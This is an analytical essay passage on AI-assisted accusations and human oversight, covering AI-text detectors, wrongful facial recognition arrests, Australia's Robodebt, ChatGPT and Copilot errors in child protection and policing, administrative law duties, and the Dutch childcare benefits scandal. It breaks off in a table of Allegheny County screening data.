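Turnitin's AI detector analysed 148,547 pieces of work at Washington State University in autumn 2024. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, calculates that a 1 per cent false positive rate would mean about 1,485 were wrongly flagged, though the true number would be lower because some of the work did come from AI. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearing-board cases about AI ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the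 detector's result was the only evidence. The hearings protected those students from punishment, but only after an instructor had accused them of cheating and they had waited for a board to meet.

The university cancelled the detector in February 2026 and does not let instructors bring a case on any detector's result alone. The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped the tool in September 2025, citing research on unreliability and bias (*Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025). Mashabane (2026) reports in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* that several South African universities have also stopped using detectors, and that many there say the results can't be conclusive evidence. Turnitin warns customers not to punish a student solely because of its score. Some of these decisions rely on studies from 2023 that no longer describe the best detectors.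 But the rule against relying on a score alone would be sound even for a very accurate detector, because a tutor still couldn't tell which flagged student was innocent.

Dropping detection software doesn't stop people from suspecting students. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had actually written them. An applicant who writes in a stiff style may therefore lose a place because of an unspoken accusation they could never answer. A good detector would make fewer such mistakes, which is a reason to prefer regulated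 use over a ban if staff will act on their hunches anyway.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

Facial recognition software compares a photograph, often from a security camera, with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. Suppose it searches a million photographs and treats 1 innocent person in 100,000 as a strong match. It will return about 10 innocent lookalikes and at most one culprit, because the culprit may not be in the database.

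Some police departments have rules against relying on a facial recognition match alone. Detroit's September 2019 policy, which the ACLU of Minnesota quotes, treated a match as only "an investigative lead" and required officers to investigate further. Four months later, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false match. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) also states that a match does not by itself justify a stop or an arrest. Yet in April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

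Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, list 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after false facial recognition matches. One is Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. In late 2019 and early 2020, someone posed as account holders at banks in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran it through facial recognition software and sent back Williams's name.

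The investigator told police in one county that the software had identified her, without explaining who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. The two emails presented a guess by unknown software as an identification and a criminal history. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the women looked alike, and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. They didn't check where she had been, although her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. She spent six months in jail in 2021, lost her job, and was released in Maryland in December with no phone or money.

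Officially, the software only assisted the detectives, who were free to disagree with the match. But comparing the two photographs did almost nothing to test the match, because the software had picked Williams for looking like the suspect. A photo lineup has the same weakness. A witness who sees the lookalike among people who resemble the culprit less will tend to choose the lookalike, and Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that two witnesses picked out Robert Dillon in one Florida case. It also reports that when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, their chief blamed the lineup and said the software had done what it was designed to do. The software had worked as designed, but the lineup was misleading because it included the person the software had supplied.

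Nobody can calculate an error rate from fourteen cases, because the number of searches police have run and the number of innocent people who pleaded guilty are unknown. Records of how police follow up a match are more informative. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) looked at 23 departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people after a software match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, according to Biometric Update. Many departments evidently break the rule that a match is only a lead.

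British police have made the same mistake. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested Because of Police Facial Recognition Technology* (Gould, 2026) is a lawyer's account of a client who spent almost 10 hours in custody. Officers had reviewed the facial recognition match and missed clear differences between him and the suspect. The officers who came to interview him saw at once that he was the wrong man.

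### What assisting requires when the output is an accusation

An AI system can assist in an accusation only if the accuser has **independent evidence**, meaning evidence that could still point to innocence if the system is wrong. At a 1 per cent base rate, the invented detector flagged 9 cheats and 20 honest students. If their tutor asks each of them to explain their essay aloud, and 8 of the cheats and 2 of the honest students can't, then 8 of the 10 who fail both tests cheated. The evidence against those 10 is much stronger than the detector's result alone. If the tutor instead only rereads the essays for the stock phrases that made the detector flag them, all 29 students will look guilty, and the tutor will become more confident for no good reason.

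Bassett and colleagues make this point about many of the ways staff try to confirm a flag. A second detector may share the first one's faults, and a student may confess because confessing seems safer than contesting the accusation. Bassett and colleagues go too far when they compare agreement between detectors to agreement between phrenologists, since researchers have tested detectors and found some to be accurate. Their objection still holds, because two detectors that both mistake stiff prose for AI writing will flag the same innocent student. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay are better evidence. For an arrest, equivalents include phone location, fingerprints, and a bank record that shows the person was in the state where the crime took place.

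Detroit has written this requirement into its rules. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup, and Indiana has enacted a similar law. This is stricter than calling the match a lead, because it specifies that a lineup is not enough confirmation. Orlando's policy, which Right on Crime quotes, instead requires the agency's "own identity determination". Police there matched a decades-old mugshot of Beau Burgess, put him in a lineup, and arrested him after a hotel employee picked him out. An officer could sincerely have regarded the lineup as the agency's own determination.

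The accused person should also have **a hearing before anyone applies the label or shares it**. A claimant, a student or a driver can often clear up a mistake in minutes, and an instructor can ask to see drafts without accusing the student of anything. At Washington State, only instructors saw Turnitin's results, so students could not raise a problem before their instructor had formed a suspicion. Police usually can't warn a suspect, because the suspect might run. The judge's review of the warrant therefore has to replace the hearing, and it can do so only if officers disclose that the case began with a face match and explain how they tested it.

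**Correction** should reach everyone who received the accusation. The police chiefs in Louisville knew which merchants had their flyer and could have written to all 800 when the judge dismissed the charge against Davis. An organisation that shares a flag should keep a list of recipients, state on every copy that software produced the flag and nobody has confirmed it, and notify the whole list if it proves false. If the emails about Kimberlee Williams had carried such a notice, police in the second and third counties would have known that nobody had really recognised her. A correction can't replace the hearing, because it can't make people forget the accusation, but it can stop the next employer or police force from acting on the error.

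### The cost of waiting

Checking accusations takes time, and the delay can harm others. A fraudster who keeps claiming takes money that could have gone to people in need, a thief who remains free may rob someone else, and a student who cheats may win a scholarship that an honest one deserved. Officials can reasonably object that critics notice false accusations because the people accused complain, but overlook the harm from slow enforcement because its victims rarely know they were affected.

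Michigan's later history supports the objection. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) says that lawmakers from both parties pressed the agency to pay people quickly during the pandemic. Michigan Capitol Confidential, citing a state audit, reported that by December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not made payments on the claims in nearly 80 per cent of them. Withholding payment kept money from fraudsters, but also from honest claimants under investigation. A rule against accusing people before someone has investigated does not help them pay their rent if the investigation takes two years.

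Institutions should separate the protective step from the accusation. An agency can pause a doubtful payment, tell the claimant which fact it needs to confirm, and set itself a short deadline to pay or explain why not. A university can delay a mark until the student has talked to a tutor. Neither has to call anyone a cheat. This works where the pause does little damage, as with a mark. It works much less well for someone who needs the money this week, so the deadline must be shorter for people with less to live on.

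Strict rules may still let some offenders go. Detroit police ran only nine facial recognition searches in 2025, and one produced a lead, according to Biometric Update. Nobody has shown how many crimes, if any, went unsolved as a result. But accusing the wrong person can also let the real offender go. One of the fraudulent cheques in Maryland carried a name unconnected with the bank accounts, and police never looked into it. While Kimberlee Williams was in jail, they had no reason to keep looking for the woman who had taken the money.

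## Organisations that adopt AI without understanding it

The Maryland police who sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest did not know whose software had picked her out, so they could not have known how often it was wrong. Organisations can know just as little about tools they bought or built themselves. Uninformed adoption means that an organisation uses an AI system without knowing what the system measures, how often it is wrong or which people it is wrong about. Oversight can then fail even when reviewers are careful and have enough time, because they lack the facts they would need to disagree with the system.

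Suppose a council buys software that flags tenants who may be illegally subletting their flats. The seller describes it as 92 per cent accurate, but if 2 per cent of tenants sublet, a program that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate. The council doesn't ask what the software measures. The developer trained it on past investigations, so a high score means that a tenant resembles people the council has investigated before, whether or not those people were subletting.

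A housing officer reviews a flag on a nurse who is rarely home in the evening, and suspects that the software mistakes night shifts for absence. To override the flag, the officer would have to tell a manager why a tool with 92 per cent accuracy is wrong about this tenant. If the council knew that half the flags on shift workers were false, the officer could cite that figure. Without it, the officer has only a hunch, and approves the flag. When the nurse complains, a complaints officer sees that the score is still high and replies that the council has confirmed its assessment. The council then records another correct flag, which makes the software look more reliable.

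The officer in this example doubted the output, so this was not automation bias. But the officer had no evidence to justify rejecting the output, so more training in scepticism or a lighter caseload would have made little difference.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money, under a scheme known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which explains how the scheme departed from earlier practice.

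The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, had for years compared the earnings recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to show an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for more precise pay records.

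Under Robodebt, DHS treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it. It sent recipients a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the result. But Australian law set benefits by what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people received help when they had little or no income.

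Suppose a cook earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$13,000 in all, and claims no benefits. The restaurant then closes, and from January to June she earns nothing and receives the full benefit. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the tax year, which runs from July to June, and the system divides it by the year's 26 fortnights. The table uses a simplified rule, under which a recipient loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above A$100 in a fortnight.

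| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What the system counted as her earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | None | Full rate |
| Overpayment the system calculated | None | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$2,600. DHS also added a 10 per cent penalty to such debts, which would bring hers to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

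Averaging leaves the annual total correct, which makes the mistake hard to see. When recipients logged on, the system prompted them to confirm the employer's name and the amount. Many did so because the amount was their income for the year, and DHS had not warned them that it would then spread the money over months when they had no work.

Income averaging is reliable only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports government data showing that fewer than 3 per cent of people on youth payments had a stable income across the year, as did about 5 per cent of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, and 5 to 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. Some people with uneven incomes really had been overpaid, but DHS was assuming a stable income that at least nine in ten people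 on those benefits didn't have.

It also had reason to expect that most people would never correct the figure. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. DHS wrote to former recipients at addresses that were sometimes years out of date, and left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. It asked for earnings details from as long as five years before, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. DHS launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

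IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system and sums up the Commission's message as a need for a human in the loop. He is right that it wasn't AI, since it averaged income with a fixed rule that could be worked out on paper. But a human step would not have been enough, because staff in the 2015 pilots handled the cases manually and still relied on the tax figure when people didn't reply. Dividing A$13,000 by 26 gives A$500 whether an official or a computer does it. The old procedure protected the cook because an officer would have found out when she had worked.

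### Five years of warnings

Lawyers and tribunals repeatedly told the government that Robodebt's averaging was unsound, so calling the scheme uninformed is slightly too generous. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, received the first warning before the scheme began.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | DSS's own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet |
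| 2017 | A senior DHS lawyer raised concerns | Took no action |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Reworked those debts and kept averaging everyone else's income |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice rejected averaging | Never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors expected to lose a test case | Recalculated the debt to nil to avoid a ruling |
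| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt | Stopped relying on it alone in November |

A deputy general counsel raised the 2017 concerns about robodebt, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the Department of Human Services' solicitors rated the claimant's chances in the test case as "very good", and that the scheme continued for another eight months.

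There is some doubt about who knew what at the start. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the 2014 advice was that averaging "did not accord with legislation", and SBS reported that DSS did not pass this advice on to DHS. But DHS must have learned of the conclusion anyway, because in February 2015 its officials told ministers in a written briefing that DSS had advised that the plan would need a change in the law. The Cabinet proposal the next month stated that no change was needed.

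The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a DHS manager had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing that proposal, and that another official had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent complaints watchdog, in 2017. It judged both to be serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either for prosecution, because too little of the evidence would have been admissible. It concluded that the other four people the Royal Commission had referred did not engage in corrupt conduct.

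The Ombudsman's investigation went much like the nurse's complaint to her council. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017, with considerable input from DHS employees, that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. This was the department's own account of the system. Ministers and officials then answered doubts by citing the report to journalists, charities and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful.

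The knowledge existed, but it did not reach the people who approved the scheme or those who received the letters. The proposal Cabinet read didn't mention averaging, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. An organisation understands a tool in any useful sense only if the people who authorise and operate it have the relevant facts. A duty to find out would have dealt with the missing evaluation of the pilots, but it would have done much less to stop officials concealing what they knew. Publishing the legal advice and the pilot results before launch would have protected better against concealment.

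The budget package that included Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. A class action settlement added about A$112 million, paid in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share this money, an average of A$3,800 each. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, and criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. People who want their loss assessed individually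 will probably wait until at least mid-2028 for payment.

### Chatbots that nobody bought

Robodebt was an official project with a budget, but employees can use a general chatbot to help make an organisation's decisions without any manager choosing to adopt it, because they need only a web browser.

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court, which had to decide whether a young child needed protection. The parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the report stated that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but also listed that doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they provided "age-appropriate toys".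 The worker's team manager reviewed and signed the report. About a week after it went to the court, a department lawyer noticed its unusual language and thin risk assessment. The department replaced the report, and the error did not change the outcome for the child.

The department had no rules, training or technical restrictions covering such tools. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13 per cent of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Its records showed those visits but not what anyone had typed. When it reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit, it found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The worker had wanted to save time and make the writing more professional, and denied entering personal information. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner concluded that the worker had probably entered personal information, including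 names. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

The commissioner blamed the error on language models, saying they "do not use reasoning or understand context". That description is out of date, and a current model would be much less likely to praise the parents for the doll. But oversight failed because the manager didn't know that software had helped write the report, and so had no reason to look for the kind of mistake software makes. The lawyer became suspicious partly because the prose was odd, and the report also contained American spellings and nonsensical sentences. Newer models leave fewer such clues, so a reviewer today would find it harder to notice that a chatbot had helped write a report.

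West Midlands Police had similar trouble in 2025. Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November, and the force advised the city's Safety Advisory Group, which considers the safety of such events. On 16 October the group decided that no Maccabi fans should attend. It relied heavily on the force's account of disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the previous year. That evidence accused a large group of people of violence, and the ban affected every travelling supporter, although it did not single out a named person.

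On 24 October the group met to reconsider, this time with a written report from the police. The report referred to a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary, the chief inspector of constabulary traces the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (Cooke, 2026). One member of the force called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

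The chief constable had told inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. He said much the same to MPs on 6 January 2026 but corrected himself within a week. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that he did not mean to mislead them, because nobody had told him that Copilot was used, but criticises his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Evidence the MPs saw suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

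It is less clear how far AI contributed to the ban. The invented match came up eight days after the group first decided to exclude the fans, so it cannot have caused that decision. However, the Home Affairs Committee found that some of the questionable claims in a police letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. According to Cooke, officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, although the senior commanders would have had them in mind.

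People introduced errors too. The written report said 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police told inspectors the number was 1,200. The report also said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas Dutch police knew of one Maccabi supporter who had been thrown into a canal. Cooke attributes the imbalance to confirmation bias. Copilot's false claims may have survived because they matched what officers already expected, which would be selective adherence. Without Copilot the force would not have cited a fictitious match, but it would probably still have exaggerated the risk from the fans.

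The IOPC (2026), the police conduct watchdog, is investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet reached findings. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate's final recommendations include strong quality checks on AI-assisted police intelligence. The inspectorate also recommends that members of safety groups declare when they have used AI. Declaring AI use seems more useful than quality checks, because it would have given both the manager in Victoria and the safety group in Birmingham a reason to check.

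### The duty to inquire

English law already has a rule, from the *Tameside* case (1977), about officials who decide without knowing enough. A newly elected council dropped an agreed plan to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils. This left it little time to choose the next year's pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

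Samiul Huq (not the Aziz Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision) explains that the judge Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

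Huq argues that the same duty applies when officials rely on AI. If an official properly considers a case, the claimant gets none of the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, however much the AI influenced the result. Under Huq's reading of *Tameside*, the official must then inquire into the tool as well as the claimant. That inquiry covers whether the tool suits the legal question, since one trained on old homelessness decisions may not. It also covers how often the tool errs, and in whose cases.

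Robodebt would have failed such an inquiry before anyone looked at error rates. The law based payments on what a person had earned in each fortnight, and averaging annual income does not show that.

Later rulings have kept the duty limited. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the court explained that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to ask and how far to pursue it. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible.

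Paul Craig, who writes on administrative law, doubts that the existing test is sufficient when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the test is sufficient, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more irrational it is to decide without knowing how reliable that recommendation is.

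An authority that asked nothing about its tool would probably lose under either approach. The approaches differ when an authority asked but accepted a poor answer. If the council with the subletting software had asked the seller for evidence and received only the 92 per cent figure, a judge applying the existing test might accept that a reasonable council could make no further enquiries. A judge following Craig would be freer to question the figure, which gave the council almost no useful information. Stricter review would require judges to assess technical evidence and expose councils to more lawsuits, but this seems justified where a tenant might lose a home. Neither approach helps someone whom a private employer or insurer turns down, because the duty applies only to public authorities.

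### Who is liable, and who has to learn

Even an authority that asks good questions may not get answers, because the developer holds some of the facts. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and money, and are not best placed to identify risks. The Committee wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it, and calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

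The present arrangement also discourages measuring errors. If a contract makes the council responsible for every wrongful accusation, the developer gains little by counting them and might lose sales to a competitor that hasn't. The council has a reason to count them but may lack the staff or access. In Michigan, the contractors who built the fraud system settled for less than a hundredth of what the state agreed to pay. Settlements don't establish fault, but a sum that small would not deter many developers.

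Developers shouldn't bear all the liability either. A developer can't control how many tenants in a town sublet, where the council sets its threshold or how many minutes a reviewer gets. It also can't test a general chatbot for every task that employees might try. It would be fairer to hold developers liable for their claims about a tool and for faults they knew of, and deployers liable for where they used it and how they checked it. Neither rule would have shifted the blame for Robodebt away from DHS, whose own officials designed it.

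The EU's AI Act makes a similar division. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell deployers how accurate it is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. A council could use this information to support an override. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, Article 13 will apply to stand-alone systems only from December 2027.

Article 4 of the Act, which took effect in February 2025, also required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that people operating AI for them had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and understanding to use it in an informed way. It did not prescribe a course or a test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, to lift this obligation from organisations and have the Commission and member states encourage literacy instead. The Parliament and the Council amended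 the Omnibus before it became law. Organisations that wrote their training policies in 2025 should check them against the amended article.

General AI literacy would be useful but not sufficient, however a requirement for it was worded. Staff also need to know about the particular tool and the particular decision. The child protection worker could have taken a course on hallucinations and still not known how often ChatGPT misread case notes. DHS officials could have passed an exam on machine learning without noticing that they were crediting people with wages from jobs they no longer had.

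### What to know before using a tool

An organisation should be able to answer these questions in writing before it lets a tool influence decisions about people:

- What does the output measure, and is that what the law or policy asks about?
- Among the people it will be used on, how often does the tool wrongly count against someone, and how often does it miss a real problem?
- Who is more likely than others to receive a wrong result?
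- What happens if information is missing or the person doesn't reply?
- Which AI tools are staff already using, and for what?
- Who can stop the tool, and what error rate would make them do so?

Automated systems can go out of date. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's view that organisations should continually assess the risks of these systems, partly because coded rules stay in place until a person changes them.

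A small check is enough to reveal that a tool is very bad. If half of all averaged debts were false, and DHS had checked 20 randomly chosen ones against payslips, the chance of finding no false debt would have been about one in a million. Showing that errors are rare requires a larger check. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of flags are false, an office needs to check about 300 flags and find no false ones. Even that is too few to judge the tool's accuracy for small groups. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the people flagged, a random 300 will include only about 15 of its members. Even if all 15 flags were correct, the tool's true error rate for that group could be as high as 18 per cent. To estimate that rate more precisely, an office has to check extra cases from the group.

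The head of a small council could fairly object that such demands will keep useful tools out. The council may have one analyst and no spare money. It has never had to prove its housing officers' error rate before letting them decide anything, so the test for software looks like a double standard. People also wait while the office investigates, and the delay itself harms someone who needs a home or has spent four years in the asylum queue.

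Councils can meet many of these objections by requiring less testing where less is at stake. A tool that corrects the grammar in letters needs only a quick check, whereas one used to accuse tenants needs a thorough trial. The council can run that trial without delaying cases by letting officers decide as usual, without seeing the tool's output, and comparing that output with the results afterwards. Councils that buy the same product can pool their findings, as long as they allow for differences between their tenants. The complaint about a double standard is fair, and councils can address it by testing officers on the same files. If officers wrongly refuse 8 per cent of applicants and the tool wrongly refuses 5 per cent, that is a strong argument for adopting the tool.

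The objection is hardest to answer where strict approval leads staff to hide their use of AI. The Victorian worker wanted to save time, and somebody at West Midlands Police used Copilot without authorisation. An organisation that takes a year to approve anything may find that its staff have already been using AI without approval. It would do better to approve low-risk uses within days, require staff to declare them, and save the long tests for outputs that could count against someone. Those tests will still delay some good tools. For DHS, the delay would have been the time needed to compare a few dozen debts from the 2015 pilots with people's payslips.

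## What the norm does for marginalised groups

Robodebt's false debts fell mostly on people with irregular work. Many tools are wrong more often about one group than another, often a group with little money or influence. Early AI-text detectors, for example, more often misjudged people writing in a second language. Whether the assist-not-replace norm protects marginalised groups depends on how the system's error rate for them compares with its rate for others, whether reviewers narrow or widen any gap, and who gets a human review at all. Prejudiced reviewers could add bias to the decisions of a fairly even-handed model, and reviewers of a biased model could correct its errors only for people able to phone during working hours.

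### Equal review and unequal harm

Suppose a fraud model screens two equal-sized groups of claimants and flags 150 innocent people in group A and 550 in group B. How many remain flagged depends on the share the reviewers clear.

| | Group A | Group B | B as a multiple of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 150 | 550 | 3.7 |
| Still accused if reviewers clear 80% of both groups | 30 | 110 | 3.7 |
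| Still accused if reviewers clear 80% of A and 60% of B | 30 | 220 | 7.3 |
| Still accused if reviewers clear 80% of A and 95% of B | 30 | about 28 | 0.9 |

Reviewers who treat everyone alike remove 440 false accusations in group B and 120 in group A. But members of group B are still 3.7 times as likely to be wrongly accused after the review, the same ratio as before it. A manager who checked only the reviewers' work would miss this disparity, because the reviewers treat both groups equally.

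To even out the result, reviewers would have to clear about 95 per cent of the innocent people in group B. They are unlikely to do that unless somebody tells them the model is skewed, and even then they would need better evidence about group B than about group A. Selective adherence tends to make them clear fewer people in group B. In the Dutch experiment, people more readily accepted a poor prediction about a teacher from a stereotyped minority. Even if reviewers clear them, all 550 people have to answer questions and wait for their money, so an office that wants equal treatment has to reduce the false flags themselves.

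### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government has paid part of parents' childcare costs under a single scheme since 2005. The tax authority runs the scheme, pays families in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 it began scoring applications with a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

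The model's developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up, so an application scored higher the more it resembled earlier incorrect ones. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people who were not Dutch citizens received higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since two families with otherwise identical applications could get different scores because one was not Dutch.

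The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to the families with the highest scores and sent their files to a civil servant, who could label a parent a fraudster. Formally, the model only assisted, but the civil servant had no information about why an application had scored highly. The Dutch reviewers, unlike DWP's, knew that a model had picked out the file, so the score could influence them, and they had no way to check it.

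Under the rules, almost any mistake, such as a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share, allowed the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. Poorer families owed more, because the scheme covered up to 96 per cent of their costs and only a third of a rich family's. For childcare costing €10,000, a poor family could owe €9,600 and a rich one about €3,300. If a parent with the fraud label owed more than €3,000 in total, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, so it had a reason to keep finding fraud.

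When a model chooses which files people review, one group can be harmed much more than another even if every reviewer is fair. For example, two groups of 1,000 families might each have a small mistake in 20 per cent of their files. The model sends reviewers 50 files from the first group and 150 from the second, and they correctly find mistakes in 10 and 30 of them. Three times as many families in the second group lose their benefits because reviewers were sent three times as many of that group's files. If the model later learns from these results and counts unopened files as correct, the second group will appear to make mistakes three times as often.

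Some staff treated people unfairly. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Civil servants also picked out families with Caribbean roots themselves, without the model, and called them an "Antillean nest". The tax office kept a separate list of suspected fraudsters as well. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports an internal finding that the tax office had instructed staff to use nationality and appearance when judging the risk of fraud.

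Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some lost their homes or their marriages. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. It also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

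The data protection authority found that the tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014. The tax authority still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It was later fined €2.7m, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). The tax authority says it stopped using dual nationality in the model in October 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

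How much of this to blame on the model is uncertain, and Amnesty International itself calls it a small but important part of the scandal. Removing citizenship from the score would have spread the investigations more evenly, but a family could still have lost everything over a signature. The human step failed partly because reviewers had to look for anything wrong with a file, which is much easier to find than fraud.

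Dutch agencies have kept profiling people since. In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an advisory body created partly because of the scandal, recommended pausing data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards exist. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the commission also cited students with a migration background whom officials had wrongly flagged over housing-related grants.

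### Child protection workers in Pittsburgh and Colorado

Reviewers seem to have done better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones to report possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on public records about the family.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that the workers had reduced the racial disparity in the tool's recommendations. The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated their analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of children whose cases went to an investigator, among reports where workers had a choice.

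| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

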